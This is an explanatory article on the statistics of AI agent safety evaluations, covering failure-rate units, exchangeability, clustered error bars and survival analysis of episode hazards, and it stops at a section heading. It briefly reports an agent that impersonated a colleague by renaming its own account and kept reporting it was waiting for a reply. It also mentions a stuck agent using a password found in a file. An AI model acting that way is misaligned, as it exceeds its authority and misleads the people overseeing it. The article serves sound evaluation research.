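# When the timing of model failures matters in safety evaluation

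## Episodes, failures and failure rates

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does things its developers don't want it to do, such as helping someone build a weapon, leaking a password or deleting files without being asked. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and some governments run their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research and the handling of requests that touch on the company's usage policy, among other areas. Testers usually report the results as a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. A model that misbehaves in 2 out of 100 trials has a failure rate of 2%.

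The failure rate may be enough to evaluate a chatbot that answers unrelated questions. It is less informative about a system that works through a long job, where each action depends on earlier ones and the job may run far longer in real use than in the test. Two such systems can have the same failure rate but carry very different risks because one tends to fail early and the other late.

### What an evaluation records

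The simplest evaluation sends a language model one prompt and grades one reply, but many evaluations now test agents. An agent is a model plus surrounding software, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls a "harness". The harness builds the model's input, runs the tools the model calls, such as a web browser or command line, and keeps track of progress. The model produces an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the input, and the model uses the longer input to produce another action. This repeats until the task ends or the run reaches a limit on time or money.

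An *episode* is one complete run, from its first input to its end. A *step* is one action or reply within an episode, usually called a "turn" in a conversation. The *context* is the text the model can see when it acts, including its own earlier output. The context changes with every step, so the model acts under different conditions at step 40 than at step 1. An *attempt* is one try at producing a particular result, such as an attacker's try at extracting a forbidden answer or a fresh run at a task. It can take a single step or a whole episode. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "attempt" or "trial" only for a complete run at a task. In wider use, a trial is whatever unit the tester counts.

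Wang and colleagues discuss a released log in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to somebody else. It reported that it was still waiting for a reply for the remaining 81 steps of the episode, which lasted 98 steps and 22 minutes. The agent never completed the task, which is one kind of failure. It also changed an identity record without authority, which would have been a safety failure even if the server had started on time.

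A *failure* is whatever event the evaluation defines as unsafe or wrong, and differences in the definition change the measured failure rate. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an episode as unsafe if the agent executed at least one action that broke a safety criterion. Actions that the agent only proposed, or that a safeguard blocked, do not count. The paper also excludes from the denominator episodes in which the graders found no violation but could not settle every judgment. If 2 episodes in 100 are unsafe and another 20 are unresolved, this exclusion raises the failure rate from 2% to 2.5%.

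Any "at least one violation" rule also gives a momentary slip the same weight as an hour of misconduct. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robotic manipulation, therefore adds the number of violations per episode and how long they last. Outcomes can also mislead about causes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly analyses transcripts, the full records of episodes, alongside outcome statistics, partly because a bug in the test can stop an agent from solving a task and make it look less capable than it is. On a safety test, the same bug would make the agent look safer than it is, because an agent that crashes at step 3 cannot leak anything at step 30.

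### What "a 2% failure rate" can mean

If an agent has a reported failure rate of 2%, its risk per step can differ about fiftyfold depending on whether the trial is a step or a 50-step episode. If the trial is a step, and the risk is the same at every step, the chance of completing 50 steps without a failure is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so about 64% of 50-step episodes would contain a failure. If the trial is an episode, only 2% of episodes contain a failure, and the risk per step averages about 0.04%.

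If each trial is one attempt, the overall risk depends on the number of attempts rather than the length of the job. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt who can make 50 attempts succeeds at least once about 64% of the time, again assuming nothing changes between attempts. The same arithmetic applies to successes. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that passes 75% of its trials passes three in a row only about 42% of the time.

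Published metrics mix these units. The violation rate in *AI Agent Systems* (2026) is an average over runs, while one of the paper's measures of human intervention divides all interventions by all steps. If nine runs last ten steps each and need no intervention, and a tenth lasts 100 steps and needs three, a supervisor intervenes in 10% of the runs but only 1.6 times per 100 steps.

Steps are also an unreliable denominator because the length of a run partly depends on how badly it went. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty. For example, if the agent that renamed its account committed no other violation, its failure rate per step was about 1%, but it would have been about 6% if the agent had given up instead of waiting for 81 further steps.

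A tester can also measure failures per opportunity. *SafeManip* reports violations mainly per triggered event, meaning each time a safety rule came into play, so that a robot does not score well merely by never reaching the dangerous part of the task. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend publishing both per-step and per-episode rates. Per-step rates show where violations occur and which tools trigger them, while the episode is usually the unit in which harm happens and on which a release decision should be based.

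### Independence and the error bar

Multiplying 0.98 by itself is legitimate only if the chance of failure stays the same and the trials are *independent*, which means that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Separate episodes can come close to this if the tester resets everything between them. They will still not all end alike; *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists random sampling of the model's output, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure itself as sources of variation. Steps within an episode are a different matter, because they share a context and an environment that the agent is altering as it goes. Mistakes there can "propagate and compound", in the words of Anthropic's guide. (A count can get by on a weaker condition, exchangeability, under which shuffling the outcomes leaves their joint probability unchanged.)

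When n trials are independent and share one chance of failure p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in n coin tosses. The usual error bar comes from this distribution and uses the standard error of the failure rate, √(p(1 − p)/n). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the general rule, which is to divide the standard deviation by √n. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate should contain the true rate in about 95% of repetitions of the test. For 10 failures in 100 episodes, the standard error is 3 percentage points and the interval runs from about 4% to 16%.

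That calculation relies on an approximation that holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. With 10 failures in 100 trials, the result is still fairly close to the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, which runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. With no failures, the simple formula gives an error bar of zero width, even though a system with a true failure rate of 3% would have no failures in 100 trials about one time in twenty.

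An error bar also depends on which quantity is being estimated. NIST distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a sample from an unseen population, so its error bars apply to the second quantity. Neither quantity describes when failures occur. Running a hundred thousand ten-step episodes would shrink the error bar almost to zero but provide no data on what happens after step 10.

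### Hazard, and two agents that both score 10%

The *hazard* is the chance of a first failure at a given step, among episodes that have reached that step without one. Mortality tables work the same way: the risk of dying at 80 is the risk for people who are alive on their eightieth birthday. To find the chance that an episode gets past step N with no failure, multiply together the chances of surviving each step:

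(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N)

where h₁ is the hazard at step 1, and so on. Wang and colleagues give this as the general form. If the hazard is 1% at every step, the product falls below one half at step 69. They offer the constant case only as a baseline, since agents recover from some errors and since one error can change the odds of the next.

Suppose two agents are each tested on 100 episodes of up to ten steps, and a failure ends the episode. Agent A fails in one episode at each step from 1 to 10, while Agent B fails in five episodes at step 9 and five at step 10. No episode breaks off for other reasons (censoring) or ends early because the agent has finished (a competing event), so the hazards are simple fractions.

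| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per episode | 10% | 10% |
| Failures per step taken | 1.05% | 1.01% |
| Hazard at step 1 | 1% | 0% |
| Hazard at step 10 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Episodes that fail within 5 steps | 5% | 0% |
| Episodes that fail within 20 steps, if the late hazard persists | about 19% | about 46% |

A and B have the same usual score, with the same error bar. Their failure rates per step are also almost equal, since A took 955 steps in all and B took 995. Yet a company with five-step jobs should prefer B, and one with twenty-step jobs should probably prefer A.

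The twenty-step figures extend each model's hazard past step 10. Ninety of B's 100 episodes get past step 10 without a failure. If the hazard is about 5% at each further step, 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of those episodes get through ten more steps. That leaves 54 episodes without a failure and 46 with one. The same calculation for A, at about 1% per step, leaves 81 without a failure.

B's pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. If each of its ten failures had been equally likely to fall on any of the ten steps, independently of the others, the probability of all ten falling on the last two would be about one in ten million. B's behaviour after step 10 is much less certain, and the 46% figure depends on the assumption behind it. Steps 9 and 10 may have contained the only dangerous part of the task, in which case B's failure rate stays at 10% however long the job runs. Or the risk per step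 may still be rising. If it were 10% from step 11 onwards, B would fail in 69% of twenty-step episodes. The 100 test episodes are equally consistent with all of these possibilities, but if the step of each failure was recorded, they do show that B needs a longer test. For much the same reason, Qi and colleagues recommend recording the number of steps until the first violation, which distinguishes agents that fail immediately from agents that drift into unsafe behaviour.

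### Agents that work for days

Agents now work for much longer than ten steps. From 7 to 17 August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the agents worked largely autonomously for 11 days and produced about six billion tokens (word fragments). One researcher gave occasional high-level instructions about which theorems to tackle soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, humans wrote no mathematics or code beyond a one-line statement of the goal.

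In several earlier failed attempts, the agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They failed to do the job, but there is no suggestion that they caused harm. Anthropic does not say at what step these failures began, but they resemble agent B more than agent A, and a test that stopped during the early success would have missed them. The effort succeeded after the team moved the agents to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which. So the risk of a late failure depended on the harness as well as the model, and a tester who changes the harness has to measure that risk again.

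In a second, larger and shorter run, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and that a separate monitor reviewed each of the team's actions. If only executed actions can count as failures, the failure rate would exclude anything the classifier blocked.

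Very small hazards add up at this scale. A constant hazard of one in 10,000 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 10,000 steps. Measuring the failure rate per episode directly is hardly practical, since repeating the 11-day run a hundred times would consume about 600 billion tokens. A tester is far more likely to run many short episodes and extrapolate, and the answer then depends on how the hazard changes after the last observed step.

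## What a failure count assumes about order

The two agents that both scored 10% differed only in when they failed, which a failure count doesn't record. If the outcomes are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability, their order adds no information about the failure rate beyond the count. Exchangeability is more plausible for some parts of an evaluation than for others.

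### Exchangeable and independent outcomes

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) defines outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. If 1 marks a failure and 0 a trial without one, this means that all sequences with the same number of 1s are equally probable. For example, the sequences 100, 010 and 001, each with one failure in three trials, must have the same probability.

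Independent outcomes meet this condition if and only if they share the same chance of failure. Suppose step 1 carries a 1% risk and step 2 a 10% risk. A failure at step 1 alone has probability 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.9%, while a failure at step 2 alone has probability 0.99 × 0.10, or 9.9%, so order matters even though neither step affects the other.

Outcomes can also be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 10%, the tester thinks both equally likely, and the steps are independent once the rate is fixed. The chance of a failure at step 1 is 5.5%. If the model fails at that step, the 10% rate becomes ten times as probable as the 1% rate, so the tester's estimate of the chance of a failure at step 2 rises to 9.2%, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

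The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made exchangeability central to statistics. Fortini and Petrone stress that he meant it as a judgement that the order of the results is uninformative, rather than as a physical property of whatever produces them. A tester who reports only a count has made that judgement, perhaps without noticing, and it can be wrong.

### De Finetti's theorem and the count

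De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s is a mixture of independent sequences. The probability of a particular run of n outcomes containing s failures is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dπ(p)

where p is a failure rate common to all the trials and π is a probability distribution over its possible values. The outcomes behave as if somebody had drawn p once from π and then tossed a coin with that bias n times.

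The formula does not include the positions of the failures. Two records with the same s and n therefore give the same evidence about p, and a tester who has the count and the number of trials can learn nothing more about p from the order. Statisticians call such a summary *sufficient*. Fortini and Petrone add that as an exchangeable sequence grows, the probability it implies for failure on the next trial converges to the observed failure rate. This is the formal case for testing a model many times and reporting one percentage.

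The theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever, which episodes can't. In a two-step test where a coin toss decides which step contains a trap, and the agent always falls into it, the outcomes 10 and 01 are equally likely and therefore exchangeable. But a failure at step 1 cuts the risk at step 2 to zero. No mixture of coins can do that, because a failure is never evidence for a lower failure rate. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) shows that the first k of n exchangeable outcomes of two kinds are within a distance of 4k/n of the nearest mixture, so ten steps from an exchangeable thousand are within 0.04 of one. Even in the trap example, exchangeability makes all orders with the same failure count equally likely.

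### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. A red draw represents a failure. The probability of red-red-black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The probability of black-red-red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, as is the probability of red-black-red. The draws are exchangeable, meaning that reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability, even though a red first draw raises the chance of red on the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

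The Pólya urn began as a model of contagion, and it can naturally be read as an agent for which each failure makes later failures more likely. De Finetti's theorem gives a second reading, in which a failure probability p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and each run then fails independently with probability p. The probability of two failures followed by a success is then ∫p²(1 − p)dp = 1/12, the same as for the urn. The two mechanisms assign the same probability to every sequence of every length, so we could not distinguish them from any number of logged runs.

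Rising risk after a failure therefore doesn't prove that order matters or that the failure caused anything, because some episodes may have been harder than others from the start. An experimenter can still distinguish the mechanisms by intervening, since adding a red ball to the urn raises the later risk and there is no equivalent way to change the coin.

### Wider error bars

Exchangeability justifies ignoring order when counting failures, but the usual error bar also requires independence. Suppose a test covers 2,000 steps in 100 episodes of 20, and 2% of the steps are failures. If the steps are independent, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000), or 0.31 percentage points. If any two steps in the same episode have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, because each step is correlated with 19 others. The standard error becomes 0.53 points, about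 what 690 independent steps would give, and the 95% interval widens from 1.4–2.6% to 1.0–3.0%.

The general factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. Survey statisticians call it the *design effect*, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes it to the statistician Leslie Kish.

With a correlation of 0.1, a step in this example has an 11.8% chance of being a failure if another given step in the same episode was one, compared with 2% on average. The correlation also concentrates failures in fewer episodes. If steps were independent, 33% of the 20-step episodes would contain at least one failure. Only about 20% would if each episode behaved like a Pólya urn that starts with 0.18 red balls and 8.82 black ones, which gives the same average and correlation. So a tester who calculates the episode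 rate as 1 − 0.98²⁰ could be badly wrong even though the steps are exchangeable.

In 2024 Miller brought the correction for grouped data to language-model evaluations. His formula does not require the tester to know ρ:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different trials in the same group, or *cluster*, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two trials' scores and s̄ is the overall average. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which puts the same maths questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one.

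Most of the work since then concerns repeated runs of the same task, where the correlations are far higher than 0.1. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports eight runs of an agent on each of 150 tasks, with an overall success rate of 68%. The agent succeeded in all eight runs on 77 tasks and failed in all eight on 28. If every run had an independent 68% chance of success, about seven tasks would succeed all eight times and almost certainly none would fail all eight.

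In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation directly by giving 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompts. A run failed if the website's judge rejected the code. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent made the error bars about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on the fixed set of 99, it made them about twice as wide as they should be, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty as random noise. The right error bar depends on which of the two the tester wants to estimate, which is the distinction NIST draws.

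In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) write the variance of a score over M tasks, each run N times, as (τ² + w/N)/M, where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and w is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 0.073, while treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 0.025. The tasks' success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. For that spread, the formula gives an expected standard error of about 0.068, which would fall only to 0.065 with unlimited runs per task, so reducing it further requires more tasks.

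Some agent studies now follow this advice. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) clusters its standard errors by task, and the software library *evalci* (2026) automates the calculation. Clustered standard errors come out too low when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) had only 15 tasks, so it calls its intervals approximate. The problem is worse for a hundred safety episodes built from five scenarios, because they form only five clusters.

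Published safety results often leave out what a reader needs to correct for dependence between trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reported harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but readers can't work out from the card what share of those responses were harmful, which is what matters to users. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found none that reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

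### Where exchangeability is plausible

A failure count works best for separate episodes on tasks drawn at random from one pool, with everything reset between episodes. The order of the episodes then doesn't matter, unless the developer updates the model halfway through or the tester runs the easy tasks first.

Repeated runs of one task are close to exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. The usual model treats them as independent given the task's failure rate, which makes them exchangeable within the task even if they are strongly correlated in the pooled data. Zhou and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if the provider stores and reuses earlier answers, or if its service drifts over time. They could not check for drift because they sent the runs in batches and did not know the order in which the provider processed them. Recording each run's start time would be an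 easy improvement.

It is much harder to defend treating steps within a run as exchangeable, because the context and environment change as the run proceeds. Most tasks also have a natural order. For example, an agent reads files before it deletes them. In *From Features to Actions* (2026), failures on a test of airline customer service reflected gradual deterioration along the run, especially in keeping track of the state of the task. On AssistantBench, a test of open-ended web tasks, a few decisive mistakes accounted for the failures. Gradual deterioration is hard to reconcile with exchangeable steps. Decisive mistakes might be compatible with them if they were as likely early as late, but a list of causes doesn't show whether they were.

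Attempts by a single attacker are exchangeable only if the attacker ignores the responses. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the last reply, Kaur considers this one trial rather than a hundred. A second trial would require restarting the campaign with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

### Transition counts

When steps affect their successors, a weaker symmetry may still hold. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, call a sequence *partially exchangeable* if any two versions of it with the same starting state and the same transition counts are equally probable. A transition count is the number of times one particular state directly follows another. With only two states, failure (1) and no failure (0), there are four such counts. All three of these eight-step records start with 0 and contain three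 failures:

| Record | 0 then 0 | 0 then 1 | 1 then 0 | 1 then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00011100 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 01010100 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 01110000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The plain failure rate is 3/8 in every row, but the transition counts distinguish 00011100, where two of the three failures are followed by another failure, from 01010100, where none are.

Transition counts are also the same for 00011100 and 01110000, although the burst of failures comes earlier in the second. Partial exchangeability therefore allows for failures that come in runs, but not for a risk that climbs steadily through the episode. A tester who suspects that the risk is climbing also needs to know the step at which each failure occurred.

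Diaconis and Freedman proved that a partially exchangeable sequence is a mixture of Markov chains if it keeps returning to its starting state. A Markov chain is a process whose next-state probabilities depend only on the current state. Halberstam and Hutchcroft (2024), in *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes*, show that the result can fail without these returns, using the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, and so on. It's partially exchangeable, since no other order has the same start and transitions, but the move after each number depends on whether this is the first or second visit. They also proved Diaconis and Freedman's 1980 conjecture, which implies that even without returns, at most one partially exchangeable process has a given start and set of transition counts.

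An agent resembles the counterexample if its state is its entire context, because a context that grows at every step never repeats. The tester therefore has to choose coarser states, such as "last command succeeded" and "last command failed", and hope that they capture what matters. Real episodes are also short. *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (Zaman, 1986) shows that a stretch of a finite sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains, but only if the sequence is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't shift over time. A long agent run may not be stationary.

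### A shuffle test for order

If the steps within each episode are exchangeable, all orders with a given number of failures are equally probable (McGill University course notes, 2023). The observed order should then look like a random shuffle, which a tester can check without estimating any rate.

Before looking at the results, the tester picks a statistic that would reveal the suspected pattern, such as the number of failures in the second half of each episode for rising risk, or the number of back-to-back failures for failures that come in runs. A program then shuffles the outcomes within each episode, recomputes the statistic over all the episodes, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value as extreme as the real one, that is evidence against the steps being exchangeable.

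Simple cases can be worked out by hand. Suppose 12 episodes each run for the full 20 steps, even after a failure. Each contains one failure, and 10 of the 12 failures occur after step 10. Under exchangeability, each failure is equally likely to fall in either half, so the probability of 10 or more falling in the second half is 79/4,096, or about 1.9%.

The shuffling has to stay within episodes to keep each episode's failure count fixed. Moving outcomes between episodes would spread the failures of a few hard episodes over all the others, and the real data would then seem to have too many back-to-back failures. A set of Pólya urns would pass this test, as it should, even though the draws are dependent.

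A significant result doesn't establish why the failures came late. The model may get worse as its context grows, or the task's only dangerous command may be at step 15. A non-significant result is even weaker evidence, since a dozen failures are enough to detect only a strong pattern.

The test doesn't work when a failure ends the episode. The failure is then always the last step, whatever the risk was, and the shuffles move it to earlier steps, where it would have ended the episode sooner. The agent whose ten failures fell one at each step from 1 to 10 had a nearly constant hazard. In a shuffle, the chance that all ten failures would land on the last step of their own episodes is 1/10!, or about one in 3.6 million. The test would therefore show very strong evidence of an order effect in an agent that has almost none. Failures that lengthen an episode cause the opposite error. The agent that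 renamed its account waited for 81 more steps, which makes its failure look early. In both cases, it is better to compare hazards.

### When a count of episodes is enough

A failure rate per episode is still valid for a deployment that resembles the test, even if the steps inside an episode depend on one another. One error may cause another, and the risk may rise or fall from step to step, but each episode still ends with or without a failure, and those outcomes can be exchangeable with the outcomes in deployment. If an agent fails in 10% of ten-step jobs, always at step 9 or 10, a company that runs only ten-step jobs of the same kind can use the 10% rate without knowing when the failures happen.

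Failure counts can be quite informative. Kaur argues against dismissing safety benchmarks and calculates that, if the true failure rate were 1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 299 approximately independent trials. Seeing none is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1%, and this inference doesn't require a model of when failures occur.

The test has to resemble real use in its mix of tasks. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts at one task and 80% at another. Its overall success rate is 35% if three quarters of the work is the harder task, and 50% if the two are equally common. More attempts at the tested tasks cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. Kaur extends the point to safety, arguing that a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless an assumption links the test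 to real use. She compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found measurable differences, though she notes that the queries represent ordinary use, not deliberate attacks.

It also has to cover episode length. Observing no failures in 299 episodes of 20 steps does not bound the failure rate of 200-step episodes without an assumption about the hazard after step 20.

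## Estimating how the risk of failure changes during an episode

When a failure ends the episode, shuffling the steps can't show whether the risk is rising, so a tester has to estimate the hazard. They can do this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study patients who die, recover or move away at different times. Most of the difficulty comes from episodes that stop without a failure.

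### Hazards and survival curves

If T is the step at which an episode first fails, the hazard at step t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The chance of getting past step t without a failure, now written S(t) and called the *survival function*, is the same product as before:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

To estimate the hazard at a step, the tester divides d, the number of episodes that fail there, by n, the number still running when the step begins. Using d/n as the hazard for each step in the product gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Its graph against t is a staircase that drops wherever an episode failed.

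The area under the staircase up to some limit is the *restricted mean survival time*, the average number of steps an episode lasts before it fails or reaches the limit. For the two agents that each failed in 10% of ten-step episodes, this average is 9.55 steps for Agent A, which failed at a steady rate, and 9.95 for Agent B, which failed only at the end.

If every episode either fails or reaches the same last step, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at that step is one minus the failure rate, or 90% for both agents. The curve then shows when failures happen but doesn't change the overall failure rate. If some episodes stop earlier without failing, the estimate can differ from one minus the failure rate.

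### Censored episodes

Suppose a tester runs 100 episodes of a task that takes far more than 20 steps. A random half have a limit of 10 steps, and the rest have a limit of 20. Five episodes fail in the first 10 steps, three with the short limit and two with the long one. The other 47 short episodes stop at step 10. The other 48 long episodes continue, and six of them fail by step 20.

The 47 short episodes are *censored*, meaning that observation stopped before any failure, so we don't know whether they would have failed later. A plain count gives 11 failures in 100 episodes, or 11%, but it treats those 47 as safe up to step 20. Dropping them gives 11 in 53, or 21%, which is too high because it excludes the short episodes that went well but keeps the three that failed. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each episode for as long as it ran. The chance of surviving is 95/100 for the first ten steps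 and 42/48 for the next ten. Multiplying these gives 83%, so the estimated risk of failure over 20 steps is 17%.

This works only if the censored episodes had the same future risk as those that continued. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* (Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas, 2021) calls this condition independent censoring. Choosing the limits at random guarantees it here. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) requires the test design to fix the cutoff, so that the cutoff does not depend on what the agent does.

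A step limit meets that requirement, but a limit on tokens or money may not, because a struggling agent can use up its tokens in fewer steps and may also be the agent most likely to do something unsafe. Measuring time in tokens instead of steps would avoid the problem, since every episode would then have the same limit. The problem is worse if a human or a monitor halts agents that look dangerous, because this removes the episodes that were about to fail. Bouke treats such a stop as a separate outcome that competes with failure, not as censoring.

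Telling the agent its limit doesn't bias the estimate up to that limit. But it may change how the agent behaves near the limit, so the result may not apply to a longer test.

Published evaluations rarely include the information these calculations need. Bouke audited 102 multi-step safety evaluations of agents from January 2025 to September 2026, and 79 either did not distinguish running out of budget from failing or did not mention doing so. Without that distinction, a reader can't work out how many episodes were still at risk at each step. Only 26 released even some of their step-by-step records, and for 90 it was unclear whether the agent knew its budget. Some of this coding required judgement, and a second coder agreed on roughly three quarters of a sample for the budget question and similar ones. But resolving every doubtful case the other way would raise the 79 to 90.

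### Finishing the task as a competing event

Most agents stop because they have finished. An agent that has finished can't fail later in that episode, so finishing is a *competing event*. In the example below, 100 episodes run for up to three blocks of equal length, and an unsafe action ends the episode.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes at risk | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Unsafe actions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
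| Episodes that finish at the end of the block | 48 | 28 | 18 |
| Hazard | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Cumulative incidence | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier, with finished episodes censored | 2% | 5.9% | 15.3% |

*Cumulative incidence* is the share of all episodes that have failed by a given point. Each block adds its hazard multiplied by the share of episodes still running when it starts:

(1 × 2%) + (0.5 × 4%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 6%

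Bouke gives the general formula, in which an episode stays at risk only until it fails, finishes or ends in any other way. With no censoring, the formula gives the plain count of 6 in 100. When some episodes are censored, the *Aalen–Johansen estimator* estimates the same quantity, using the Kaplan–Meier method to calculate the share still running.

The 15.3% is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.90), which treats finished episodes as censored. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have interpreted such figures as the risk in "an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist". For an agent, that would be a world where it never finishes early.

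A company that plans to give the agent a similar mix of tasks, and to let it stop when it finishes, should use the 6%. A supervisor watching an agent that has just entered block 3 should use the 10%. The 15.3% is a forecast for an agent that runs through all three blocks, perhaps because its tasks are longer, and the forecast is right only if finishing early is unrelated to the risk of failure.

How long an episode lasts is usually related to its risk of failure. Easy tasks end sooner and may involve fewer dangerous commands. A stuck agent may start looking for workarounds, such as using a password it found in a file. The 20 episodes that reached block 3 were therefore probably riskier than the 80 that didn't, and the rising hazard may reflect which tasks were left rather than any change in the agent.

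The 15.3% estimate depends on how likely the finished episodes would have been to fail had they continued. If their hazard had been half that of the episodes still running, 10.7% of all episodes would have failed by the end of block 3. If it had been twice as high, 24.3% would have. The data alone show only that the figure is between 6% and 82%. The low end assumes that none of the 76 episodes that finished after block 1 or block 2 would have failed by the end of block 3, and the high end assumes that all of them would have. More episodes of the same kind would not narrow this range because, as *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out, the assumption that competing events are independent is untestable. A tester who needs this number has to run tasks that last for three blocks.

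Doctors have made the same mistake with patients who go home. Piovani and colleagues describe a study of people in hospital with COVID-19 in which the outcome is mechanical ventilation or death within 28 days. Censoring patients when they leave hospital inflates the estimated risk, because it assumes that they faced the same risk as those still in hospital. They recommend counting discharged patients as event-free until day 28, since relapse in that time is very unlikely. Treating the finished episodes above the same way keeps all 94 in the denominator and brings the estimate back to 6%. But this would be wrong for an agent that leaves a program running after reporting that it has finished, because the program could still do damage.

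For agents, Wang and colleagues recommend treating successful completion as a competing event and reporting cumulative incidence. Episodes should count as censored only if they stop for a reason unrelated to the risk of failure, such as a budget cutoff.

Cumulative incidence can make an agent look safer just because it finishes faster. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of an unsafe action at every step. If one also has a 9% chance of finishing at each step, 10% of its episodes will eventually include an unsafe action. If the other has only a 4% chance of finishing, 20% of its episodes will. The agents are equally dangerous per step, but the slower one takes more steps on average. On an impossible task, neither can finish, so each will eventually take an unsafe action unless it gives up or somebody stops it. It is therefore worth publishing the hazards of failing and finishing as well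 as the cumulative incidence.

### How uncertain the late hazard is

The 10% hazard in block 3 comes from two failures in 20 episodes, with an exact 95% interval of 1.2% to 31.7%. Block 1 had two failures in 100 episodes, with an interval of 0.2% to 7.0%. The intervals overlap, so the hazard may not be rising. If blocks 1 and 3 had the same hazard, at least two of their four failures would fall in block 3 about 13% of the time.

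Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of a Kaplan–Meier estimate:

SE(t) = S(t) × √(Σ d/(n(n − d)))

The sum runs over the steps or blocks up to t. Here the standard error is 6.9 percentage points, so the interval around the 15.3% estimate is roughly 2% to 29%, even assuming that finishing is unrelated to risk. Block 3 contributes about 84% of the variance. This is typical of tests in which most episodes finish early, because they provide plenty of data on the start of a job and very little on the end, where the risk may be highest.

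### Regression for the hazard

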